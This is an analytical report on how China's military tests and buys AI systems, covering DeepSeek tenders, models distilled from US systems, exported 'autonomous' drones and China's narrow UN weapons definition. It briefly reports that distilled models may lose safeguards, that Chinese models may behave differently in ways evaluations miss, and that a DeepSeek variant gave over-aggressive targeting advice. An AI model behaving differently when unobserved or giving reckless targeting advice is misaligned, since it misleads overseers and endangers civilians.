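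### Who enforces the rules?

Chinese media present testers as strict. Science and Technology Daily (2023) profiled Cui Zigang, a navy expert on underwater weapons whose department must approve equipment before units receive it. Cui joked that the work offends people. Cui and colleagues once had little time to test a new torpedo system on a submarine that was needed for other duties. The test plan satisfied the official outline, but Cui objected that its check of the backup function was too simple.

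The profile shows that an official test outline can leave out something important, and that the quality of the trial then depends on a tester who is willing to object even when it annoys people. Because the profile was written to praise Cui, it can't establish how typical such objections are.

The PLA can also punish those responsible for poor equipment long after delivery. In an interview with PLA Daily (2019), Wang Changqin listed lifelong accountability for quality among the changes since 2012, along with efforts to build an advanced test and appraisal system. Lifelong accountability gives engineers a reason to insist on more trials, but also to conceal faults in equipment they have already signed off on.

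Corruption could undermine all these rules. Morris and Gao report that in recent years investigators have pursued several senior officials at China South Industries, Norinco and the two main state aerospace groups. In February 2025, for example, they opened a case against Liu Weidong, a deputy general manager of China South Industries. The Party also expelled Li Shangfu in 2024 over bribery. Li had led the Equipment Development Department when the 2022 test regulations took effect.

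The investigations suggest that earlier supervision of the arms industry had failed, but they don't prove that anyone faked a weapon trial. Liu had spent much of his career in the car industry, and officials can take bribes over contracts for weapons that work well.

A dishonest manufacturer could pass a short test without inventing results. Suppose a drone fails 5% of the time and has to succeed 20 times in a row. It has about a 36% chance of doing so in one attempt. If the manufacturer can quietly make five attempts and report only the best, the chance rises to about 89%. If the test requires 300 successes in a row, five attempts give a chance of only about one in a million. Requiring many trials therefore protects against selective reporting as well as bad luck, provided that someone other than the manufacturer counts the trials.

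The PLA claims the right to make the final decision, which suggests that it does the counting rather than the manufacturer. The best evidence that it counts strictly would be a record of the weapons it has rejected or sent back for more work, but the PLA doesn't publish one.

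## What the PLA buys and puts into service

The PLA has published thousands of notices about the AI it wants to buy, but it doesn't publish a list of the weapons that failed its trials. The notices are a useful check on what its officers write because they show what the PLA is prepared to pay for. They are much less useful for learning what soldiers use.

### What the PLA asked for in 9,000 tenders

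*China's Military AI Wish List* draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues found the tenders with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications and targeting. They count data collection and hardware that might run AI as "AI-related", so the collection contains far fewer than 9,000 AI systems.

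The PLA wanted software to track ships, recognize submarines from sonar recordings, help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and assess strike damage. In one tender, it wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also issued tenders for forecasts of fog or social unrest.

Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among the tenders. The PLA published them partly to attract commercial companies that hadn't worked with it before, so the collection probably overrepresents the products those companies sell, such as software and cameras. If the PLA is buying a missile that picks its own targets, it is probably doing so through a classified contract with a state arms company.

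Most of the budgets were fairly small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to finish the work. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and prototyping, and suggest that it may expect little from each project. That seems right, since few companies could develop and prove a torpedo's guidance system in three months.

Such deadlines limit how much evidence a supplier can provide. Suppose a company has 90 days, spends 60 of them building a system and runs one field trial on each of the remaining 30. Even if every trial succeeds, the company can only rule out a failure rate above about 10%, and trials run only in July won't show how the system performs in winter fog. Software that analyses stored recordings can be tested on thousands of cases overnight, but few of those recordings will come from combat.

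However, the deadlines are for delivering a prototype, which the PLA can keep testing for years. A short deadline is therefore weak evidence that the PLA does little assurance work, unless it also sends the prototype straight to combat units.

### Accuracy, explanations and human approval

Some tenders set strict numerical requirements. The PLA wanted security cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. For a system that coordinates fire and reconnaissance, it wanted communications with a fast response and "high reliability". One supplier of deepfake detection software had to provide three benchmark datasets along with four detection models. The datasets would give the PLA a way to check the product, though they would come from the supplier itself.

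An error rate like one in 10 million is much easier to write into a tender than to verify. To support it with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 million captures without an error. A thousand cameras making one capture a second would produce that many in a little over eight hours, but someone would then have to confirm that every capture was correct.

Probasco and colleagues describe no tender in which the PLA required a system to explain its outputs or wait for human approval before acting. This is notable because Chinese authors often complain about black boxes and *PLA Daily* insists that commanders make the final decision. Lim suspects that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep its promise that AI won't replace commanders.

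But the gap doesn't show that the PLA has stopped caring about explanation or approval. Probasco and colleagues quote only selected passages and didn't measure how often tenders contained such clauses. Many of the systems would advise people, so approval would depend more on a headquarters' procedures than on the software. The PLA may also put detailed requirements in unpublished contracts. Other researchers can't easily check the tenders, because they are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the citations as sensitive.

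At least one arms-industry institute asked for a way to check a model's answers. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes an August 2024 tender from the state shipbuilding group's 714th Research Institute for tools to support scientific and technical intelligence. The institute wanted functions for scoring, manually sorting and evaluating a language model's answers. It also wanted the tools to process documents at 1,000 characters a second or more. The study reports no minimum accuracy for the answers.

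### DeepSeek within weeks

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Haver found that PLA and defence-industry purchasing documents began to mention DeepSeek in February and had mentioned it more than 150 times by late May, although some of those mentions were in the same document.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of separate documents involving DeepSeek over six months of 2025. The PLA's purchasing platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so DeepSeek accounts for a tiny share of what the PLA buys. But the PLA was seeking DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release, too soon for anyone to have studied at length how R1 performs in military work.

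The Jamestown Foundation reports that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and suggests that state-owned firms adapt more slowly. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned firms still lead in AI-related military procurement overall. A young software company may understand language models better than an ordnance factory, but it probably has less experience with military trials. Many of the tenders in Probasco and colleagues' collection required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is some evidence that the business is established but little evidence of how good its product is.

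IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes further purchasing records that two US House committees published in November 2026. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on an office network. In January 2026 it wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would use DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a May request for comments, it wanted four families of Chinese models to work on an internal network with no internet connection.

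Running a model offline protects secrets and makes testing somewhat easier. A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it, so last month's test results still apply. But its faults also remain until someone installs a better version, which then needs new tests.

The PLA didn't train these models and may not know what was in their training data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee was worried about American companies, but a Chinese military unit that downloads the same model has a similar problem.

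### From paperwork to targeting

How much assurance a language model needs depends on the harm its mistakes could do. If Zhipu's model drafts a bad memo on an office network, the main harm is probably the time someone spends correcting it.

Mistakes in summaries of computer code can be more serious, because programmers may rely on them when they change military software. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that PLA researchers had used American models to summarize code. According to AsiaOne's copy of the report, members of PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

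Reuters says the unit works in intelligence and cyber warfare. Cheung (2026) thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Much of the Reuters report is based on Cheung's research for the Jamestown Foundation, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. According to Cheung, the unit's researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The Chinese model was therefore about as good as GPT-3.5 at this task, but the comparison doesn't show how good GPT-3.5 was at reading military code.

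A model trained on another model's outputs also needs its own safety tests. Chinese researchers had used Anthropic's Claude to generate training data, and the company told Reuters that such copies may lose the original's safeguards. Similarly, the results of any safety tests OpenAI ran on GPT-3.5 may not apply to a smaller model that another organization trained on its outputs.

In a notice dated 2 July, the PLA asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. If the model leaves an allergy out of a record, a doctor could prescribe a drug that kills the patient. If the same model checks the record, it may well miss its own mistake. The IANS report describes what the PLA wanted to buy and doesn't show that any military hospital uses such a system.

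The evidence that the PLA has acquired language models for intelligence work is somewhat better. Haver identified three likely purchases or attempted purchases by the PLA and the arms industry, and another 15 that were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three was for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease in online data, and the Beijing company Zhongke Wenge placed first in the bidding in December 2024. Another contractor, TRS, claimed in its 2024 annual report to have customers at the National Defense University and NUDT for a model that analyses open-source intelligence. Haver cautions that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate how well such products work.

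In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities wrote that existing language models made up facts too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Their remedy was more AI, as with many of the warnings in Bresnick's survey. They adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence and claimed that their version could support strategic planning and command decisions.

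Another team at the academy had recommended in November 2023 that the PLA introduce generative AI gradually into scientific and technical intelligence, evaluate it once it was in use and develop ways to verify its output. Evaluating a system after it enters use makes sense if analysts can check each answer against its source, but it would be much riskier for a system that directs weapons.

The PLA has also sought DeepSeek for cyber operations. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attack and defence. The unit wanted DeepSeek to help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS reports the same wording in a notice dated 10 July, which may be for the same project. A mistake on a closed range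 should do little damage, but a similar tool on the open internet could disable computers it wasn't meant to attack. The House committees didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The most dangerous uses are in command and targeting. McFaul and Bresnick found a tender for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would use DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They reported that a variant they thought more suitable sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments.

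Evaluations by defence research institutes also found that response times fluctuated, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests had used small samples. Small samples could easily hide the first two problems.

These evaluations show that somebody in the Chinese defence establishment is testing DeepSeek and reporting unwelcome results. They don't show whether the officers who wrote the tender for unmanned vehicles had read them, or whether a bad result could stop the project.

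| Use | What a mistake could do | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Office documents | Waste time and spread false information | Tender |
| Summaries of military code | Introduce faults into software | Working research model |
| Medical records and decisions | Harm a patient | Tender |
| Open-source intelligence | Mislead a commander | Supplier's claim to have military customers |
| Cyber training | Do little damage on a closed range, possibly much more outside it | Tender |
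| Command of unmanned vehicles | Send weapons against the wrong target | Tender and research evaluations |
| Target recognition with a distilled model | Cause an attack on a civilian or friendly ship | Trials in simulated operations |

These uses may not stay separate. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a single DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Officers who see good translations every day may come to trust the flight-path analysis too, even if nobody has tested it properly. If they use that analysis to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, they will be using a system bought partly for paperwork in targeting.

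### What a tender or a parade can prove

Some writing about these purchases too quickly infers what the PLA has from what it wants. McFaul and Bresnick argue that their findings show the PLA "deploying" leading Chinese models for military use, but the documents they cite are requests. They also acknowledge that the documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. The PLA may well be using such models widely, but proving that would require other evidence.

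A tender shows that a military organization wanted something and had some prospect of paying for it, and a contract award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the product worked. If one in ten of the 9,000 tenders led to a working prototype, and one in ten of those prototypes entered service, the PLA would have 90 new systems. If both rates were one in three, it would have 1,000. Probasco and colleagues had no data on either rate, or on how well the products performed.

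Research papers describe prototypes, usually old ones. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so the recent papers report experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. By the time foreigners read about a fault, Chinese engineers may have fixed it or the PLA may have bought a different model.

At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, China displayed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to accompany crewed fighters, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The display shows that China had built at least mock-ups of these weapons and wanted people to see them. A drone can be paraded on a truck without working software, so the parade is no evidence that its target recognition has passed a trial.

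A weapon is in operational service when an ordinary unit has it, trains with it and could take it to war. Good evidence would be repeated sightings at the same base, exercises in which the unit's own soldiers operate the weapon, and orders for spare parts. But a drone may be in service with its autonomous functions switched off. An observer who sees it fly can't easily tell whether software or a distant operator chose its route.

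The clearest statement that anyone uses DeepSeek comes from the arms industry. Earlier in 2025, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Because the team can check the model's suggestions with calculations and wind tunnels before anyone builds an aircraft, this use shows little about whether the PLA trusts the same model in combat.

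Some purchases may be for testing. In July 2025 the PLA wanted a server with Nvidia H20 chips to simulate what it called a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could help with modelling weapons, among many other tasks. If the PLA used it to test a weapon before fielding it, the purchase would be a sign of more assurance, though someone counting AI tenders would record it as evidence of haste.

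### What would show lighter assurance?

A military that buys many small projects with short deadlines may be careful or careless about what it fields. Suppose the PLA buys 100 prototypes, of which 20 are good enough for combat, and gives them all a quick test that passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then 18 good prototypes and 24 bad ones pass, so most of those that pass are unfit for service.

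A careless PLA would send all 42 prototypes to combat units, while a careful one would test them again first. If the second test passes 90% of the remaining good prototypes and 5% of the bad ones, about 16 good prototypes and one bad one get through, and about 93% of the fielded systems are fit for service. The tenders and delivery deadlines would be the same in both cases.

The difference lies in what happens after delivery. Several patterns would be real evidence of lighter assurance:

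- Combat units rely on prototypes that haven't completed the combat trials in the PLA's own regulations.
- The PLA accepts a system that chooses targets after the same brief tests as one that drafts documents.
- Units keep using a system after it has failed badly, or install a new model without testing it again.
- The PLA fields nearly every prototype it buys, although many of them should fail.

Researchers could look for part of this in purchasing records. If a unit buys one prototype in March and orders 200 of the same system in July, it has had little time for trials in different seasons or against a realistic enemy. The two orders would be much more informative than a single three-month deadline, but they wouldn't be conclusive, because the prototype might be the latest version of a system the PLA had been testing for years.

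Observers should also consider how much harm a mistake could cause when they interpret the speed of a purchase. A fast order for translation software is unremarkable, since even a careful military might let its staff find the faults as they work. The same speed would be alarming for software that assigns targets to drones, unless operators had to approve each attack and had enough time to do so. The published tenders rarely show how much authority the software will have once a unit receives it.

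Haver argues that the value of generative AI to Chinese intelligence will depend partly on whether the PLA judges its own experiments accurately. The same is true of weapons, because a military can buy prototypes, run two rounds of tests and still field bad systems if officers report failures as successes. This is a particular danger for the PLA, whose leaders have had to warn units about fabricated training results.

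The PLA keeps secret the evidence that would settle most of these questions, including its test results, the number of prototypes it rejected, the limits it placed on the systems it accepted, and its accident reports. Foreigners are unlikely to hear about a drone crash on a range in the Gobi Desert, though they may learn of one if the drone comes down in another country's waters.

Even a full list of accidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the PLA uses each system. Three crashes would suggest a drone is dangerous if it had flown 300 times, but would be a good record for many aircraft over 30,000 flights. A system with no accidents might be very reliable, or it might not have been used.

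## Armed drones sold abroad as autonomous

Foreigners can observe China's exported drones much more closely than the PLA's own weapons, because the buyers fly them in wars, crash them and sometimes resell them. The exports also seem to conflict with China's stated caution about AI weapons. In October 2019, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations called for a treaty on fully autonomous lethal weapons to "prevent automated killing by machines". A month later, at a conference held by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020) contrasts the two statements. The commission later cited such exports in its final report.

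### How a sales pitch became an official warning

Esper did not name a company, but Kania thinks he may have meant a weapon from Ziyan, a Zhuhai company that makes the Blowfish, a small helicopter drone. Ziyan later helped draft T/CICC 02008, the voluntary standard on testing groups of unmanned systems.

A year earlier, at the November 2018 Zhuhai airshow, Ziyan's overseas project director, Wu Xiaozhen, was handing out brochures for the Blowfish A2, a drone 62 centimetres tall with Kevlar armour. Wu told AFP that Ziyan could add an AK-47, a machine gun or "whatever the customer wants". *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), AFP's article from the show, reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks. Ehret cites no government for these claims, so they probably came from the company.

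In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, February 2019), Greg Allen wrote that Chinese manufacturers were already selling armed drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy", and gave the Blowfish A2 as the example. Ziyan said on its website that the 38-kilogram drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". Allen dated the Saudi and Pakistani talks to November 2019, nine months after the paper came out. His footnote cites Ehret's article, so the correct date is almost certainly November 2018.

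Esper's speech follows Allen's paper closely. Both mention China's drone exports to the Middle East, then its plan to export stealth drones, then the autonomous armed drones. Both quote the same sentence from Xi and describe the same programme of cheap long-range unmanned submarines. By then Allen worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The speech was therefore probably based partly on the paper, and it doesn't independently confirm what the Blowfish could do.

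In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Esper described the drones as "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* reported that he stressed the word "advertised", and interpreted this as a sign that he had some doubt about the makers' claims.

News coverage soon dropped the qualification. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) began with drones that China "advertises as having lethal autonomy", but reported in the next sentence that Esper had acknowledged China was selling drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". The article gave Ziyan's newer Blowfish A3 as an example. Asia Times repeated both sentences along with Allen's account of the negotiations. The claim thus appeared in a think-tank paper, a Pentagon speech and two news stories, but these aren't four independent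 sources on Ziyan, because they all go back to the company's website and what it told a reporter at an airshow.

### What the Blowfish may really do

The Blowfish seems to have a continuing business in the Middle East. Hannam (2026), in *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations*, reports that Ziyan appointed AxisNova Technology, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to support and manage Blowfish operations in the region for ten years. This makes earlier deliveries more plausible. But the announcement concerns maintenance and regional growth and doesn't mention weapons or autonomous attack. The public evidence also doesn't establish how many Blowfish anyone received.

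Nor does it establish how autonomous they are. A drone that "autonomously" performs a precision strike might do any of the following:

- fly itself to coordinates that an operator entered, and fire there
- follow and attack a vehicle that an operator picked out on a screen
- search an area, decide what is a target and attack it without asking anyone

The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Only the drone that searches and decides clearly meets that definition. Ziyan's other examples of autonomous missions, "fixed-point timing detection" and "fixed-range reconnaissance", sound more like following a preset plan. According to UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia*, the drones also return to base and land automatically, but this doesn't involve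 choosing targets. Kania notes that a drone's appearance wouldn't show whether it is autonomous.

Ziyan may have been able to build a drone that picks its own targets. Breaking Defense points out that software that finds anything roughly human in size and temperature is much easier to write than software that tells a civilian from a fighter. A drone that attacks without human approval also doesn't need a secure, jam-resistant link. The most alarming version of the Blowfish, one that attacks without approval and can't tell civilians from fighters, might therefore be one of the cheapest to make.

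### Drone marketing in 2026

By 2026, Chinese companies were selling much larger drones, and autonomy was only part of the pitch. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) describes the airshow due to open on 7 December as the only regular event where the public can see Chinese weapons up close, particularly export models. The state-owned maker of the CH series planned to show its CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones there. *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) stresses that the CH-9 can be equipped for three kinds of mission and that two smaller models are cheap and suited to mass production. The Wing Loong-10B had appeared at an airshow in Egypt in September, and the Chinese press praised its export potential.

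Autonomy is much more prominent in the marketing of Hongshan, a system for coordinating drones, ground vehicles and boats. It combines intelligence, simulates the battlefield and produces strike plans with AI, according to Liang (2026) in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*. Its maker also advertises "effective control and traceability". For the show, the company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that the remote machines need to make some decisions themselves to compensate for satellite delays.

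At least one Chinese arms company now advertises control alongside autonomy. Hongshan and the Blowfish don't show a trend, because they are very different products and Hongshan may not be for export. A customer would still need to find out what "effective control" means when the satellite link fails.

### What China would ban

China's position at the UN depends on how it defines the weapons it wants to ban. In 2018 its delegation listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, a definition that Allen called "bizarrely narrow". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the list and used it to describe "unacceptable" weapons:

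1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

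The paper suggests a treaty banning weapons with all five, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of war and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on the UN talks, also describes the five characteristics as a package, which makes the proposed ban very narrow. A lethal weapon may have or lack each of the other four characteristics, so there are 16 kinds of lethal weapon, and the ban covers one. The description of acceptable weapons fits at most two, because they must be controllable, stoppable and discriminating but may or may not keep learning. That leaves at least 13 kinds in neither category, although a few make little sense, such as a weapon that people fully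 control but can't stop.

| Weapon | Characteristics it has | Position under the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can recall it | Lethality | Acceptable if it complies with the law of war |
| The same drone after jamming has cut the link | Lethality, no way to stop it, arguably no human control | Outside the ban, but hard to call acceptable |
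| Drone with no link that shoots anything warm and human-sized | All except evolution | Outside the ban, though the law of war already forbids it |
| The same drone with software that keeps learning in unexpected ways | All five | Inside the ban |

The paper says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding more would narrow the ban, although the wording seems to allow a wider one. The autonomy criterion is also unclear. If an officer's order to launch counts as human intervention in the task, almost no weapon would meet that criterion.

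Kania argues that no military seems to want a weapon it can't stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already violate the law of war. It is also in an army's own interest to avoid weapons that keep learning in battle, because an enemy could manipulate what they learn. China would therefore give up almost nothing under the ban. The PLA's dictionary defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that does distinguish its targets isn't indiscriminate, so it would remain legal.

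The Blowfish would also fall outside the ban, even if everything in Ziyan's advertisement were true. It is lethal when armed with a machine gun, and it might attack without human control. But Ziyan promised "targeted precision strikes", which is close to the opposite of killing regardless of target, and it didn't advertise a drone that nobody could stop or whose abilities would grow unexpectedly.

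China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a UN meeting that November, offers general principles and no new definition. It blames the "irresponsible transfer of conventional weapons" for worsening regional tensions but does not specify which transfers are irresponsible.

### Crashed, grounded and resold

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, estimates that China sold more than 300 armed drones to at least 16 countries between 2015 and 2025. Saudi Arabia bought about 85, Pakistan about 68 and the United Arab Emirates about 30. The best-known complaints are about the CH-4B, an earlier relative of the CH-9.

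Jordan put its six CH-4Bs up for sale in June 2019. The evidence is mixed on whether they were bad aircraft, though many commentators took the sale as proof that they were. A Jordanian colonel told FlightGlobal that the air force was restructuring, shrinking and trying to operate a mix of aircraft that was easier to sustain. It was selling 29 aircraft in all, including Western transports and trainers. The National Interest's *One Nation Is Selling Off Its Chinese Combat Drones* (2019) suggested that the sale might be linked to Jordan's efforts to obtain American drones.

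However, the CH-4Bs were only two or three years old, so age doesn't explain why Jordan wanted to get rid of them. Jordan was probably disappointed with them, since FlightGlobal also cites a November 2018 report in which the air force said it was unhappy with their performance and was looking to retire them. Jordan didn't explain publicly whether the problem was the engines, the sensors, the communications or the manufacturer's support.

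Iraq's experience was worse. The Takshashila Institution reports that eight of Iraq's 20 CH-4Bs had crashed by 2019 and that a lack of spare parts had grounded the rest by 2021. Binnie (2019), citing an American inspector general, reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's CH-4s fully ready for missions. But Iraq's fleet of more than ten American ScanEagle drones had also flown only two sorties in four months, because of absent trainees, a lapsed maintenance contract and signal interference. Iraq evidently struggled to keep any drones flying, which helps explain the idle CH-4s but is less convincing as an explanation for the eight crashes.

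Algeria also lost CH-4Bs, including two that crashed a month apart in training. But problems with the drones haven't always driven customers away. Iraq has since bought the newer CH-5, and in March 2026 Saudi Arabia reportedly agreed to a $5 billion deal for a factory that could assemble 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year. The Takshashila Institution itself warns against assuming that all Chinese weapons are poor.

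These cases provide little evidence about AI. Operators mostly controlled drones of this generation remotely, according to Allen, so a crash is more likely to result from a weak engine, a lost signal or a badly trained crew than from a fault in target recognition. A Blowfish attack on the wrong people would be far more relevant, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a Blowfish attacking anyone autonomously.

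### Hypocrisy, exaggeration or a narrow definition?

Critics accuse China of hypocrisy for asking the world to ban weapons that its companies sell. The accusation has some force against the 2019 statement, because most people would take "automated killing by machines" to include a drone that carries out strikes by itself. It is much weaker against the 2022 paper, under which that drone could remain legal.

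Chinese officials may also have been sincere about some of the dangers. Allen heard them express concern about accidents and escalation in private meetings as well as in public speeches. They were talking to an American, so the private remarks don't prove much, but Allen is right that governments often lament an arms race while taking part in it. Allen thought the narrow definition was the strongest sign that China might be insincere.

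Different people write the warnings about unreliable target recognition and Ziyan's brochures, and arms salespeople don't speak for the foreign ministry. But the state can't completely disown its exporters. According to the Takshashila Institution, only authorized state-owned companies can carry out international arms transfers. If that rule applied to the armed Blowfish, a state company would have had to take part in the sale.

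Ziyan plausibly exaggerated in its advertisement to attract customers. "Autonomously" is a vague word, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the claim in public. Arms executives also had a broader interest in promoting autonomy. In October 2018, Zeng Yi of the state arms maker Norinco predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. But sales exaggeration doesn't explain why China drafted a ban that would leave such a drone legal if it worked as advertised.

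The narrow definition is probably the best of the three explanations, because it makes the diplomacy consistent with the sales whether or not the Blowfish does what Ziyan promised. China got credit for supporting a ban and gave up almost nothing. Ziyan may still have exaggerated somewhat, and there may still have been a milder hypocrisy, with diplomats using broad language in public and narrow language in the text.

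China's description of acceptable weapons conflicts more seriously with what its engineers and exporters do. The 2022 paper says that people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. An armed vehicle that keeps operating on its own when jammed, as several authors in Bresnick's survey wanted, wouldn't meet that condition. Programming the vehicle to return home or hold fire when it loses contact would solve part of this problem, but an enemy could then defeat it simply by jamming.

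The paper also says that people who use autonomous weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training". The Takshashila Institution claims that China doesn't include training in safe use when it sells weapons. That claim is about arms exports in general and may not hold for every contract. If it is true of drones that choose their own targets, China would be failing a standard it proposed itself, however narrowly it defines the weapons it would ban.

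### From foreign customers to the PLA

Poor-quality exports would be only weak evidence that the PLA accepts poor weapons, because China could easily sell weapons abroad that the PLA would reject. The PLA can demand changes from a Chinese manufacturer and punish its managers, while a foreign air force may struggle even to get spare parts. China also loses much less when a customer's drone misses its target than when one of its own does.

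Exports could even help the PLA be more careful. The Takshashila Institution argues that foreign wars let China test systems that the PLA hasn't used in combat on a large scale, and Kania thinks exports may provide data for improving them. In that case, other countries would run into some of the faults before the PLA relied on the same technology.

The lessons would be limited, however. Ehret cites Chinese media reports that Iraq had used CH-4s for at least 260 strikes against the Islamic State group. Even if all 260 had succeeded and China had received a full record of each, it could only rule out a failure rate above about 1.1%, and only against an enemy with far weaker air defences and jamming than the United States. A manufacturer that left Iraq without spare parts may not have collected such records. China would also learn nothing about autonomous targeting if an operator chose every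 target.

The most useful comparison would be between exported drones and the same models in Chinese service. In *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report*, Dominguez describes an order by PLA ground forces for helicopter-like drones during border tensions with India. The article includes a photograph of a Blowfish A2 with a rack for mortar bombs, but Chinese media didn't disclose which model the PLA ordered. If it was the Blowfish, researchers would still need to know whether the PLA bought the version in the brochure, demanded further trials or removed the autonomous functions.

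## Whether American assurance is still the heavier

A full record of the PLA's drone trials wouldn't be enough to show that China tests its weapons less than the United States does, because the comparison also depends on American standards. Those standards have changed a good deal since NSCAI made its forecast in 2021. The Pentagon has added rules and advice on testing military AI, but since May 2025 it has cut most of the office that oversees operational tests, and in January 2026 it told its staff to put speed first.

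### What American policy requires

In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish testing, which establishes what a weapon can and can't do, from the legal review and the senior review of autonomous weapons that NSCAI described.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012, calls for rigorous verification and validation of autonomous weapons, and for realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. It also requires the weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never defined this phrase precisely. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had kept it flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

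The directive is more permissive than many people think. It has never banned autonomous weapons or required a human "in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. An organization that wants to build one must pass the senior review or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

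A lot therefore depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt them one by one, it isn't clear whether the operator selected those targets. Under a lenient reading, such a swarm could avoid the senior review without anyone formally waiving it.

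The main binding American text on AI assurance is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. China's binding public rules contain nothing as specific.

Two months later, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing while engineers are still building a system. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a webinar on the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained that it ranks below the Pentagon's instructions and manuals, which set out what programmes must do, while a guidebook gives more detailed advice. The topics in this one include how to check training data, how to use synthetic data, how much of a model testers can see and how soldiers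 will use the finished system. Chinese engineers complain about several of the same problems.

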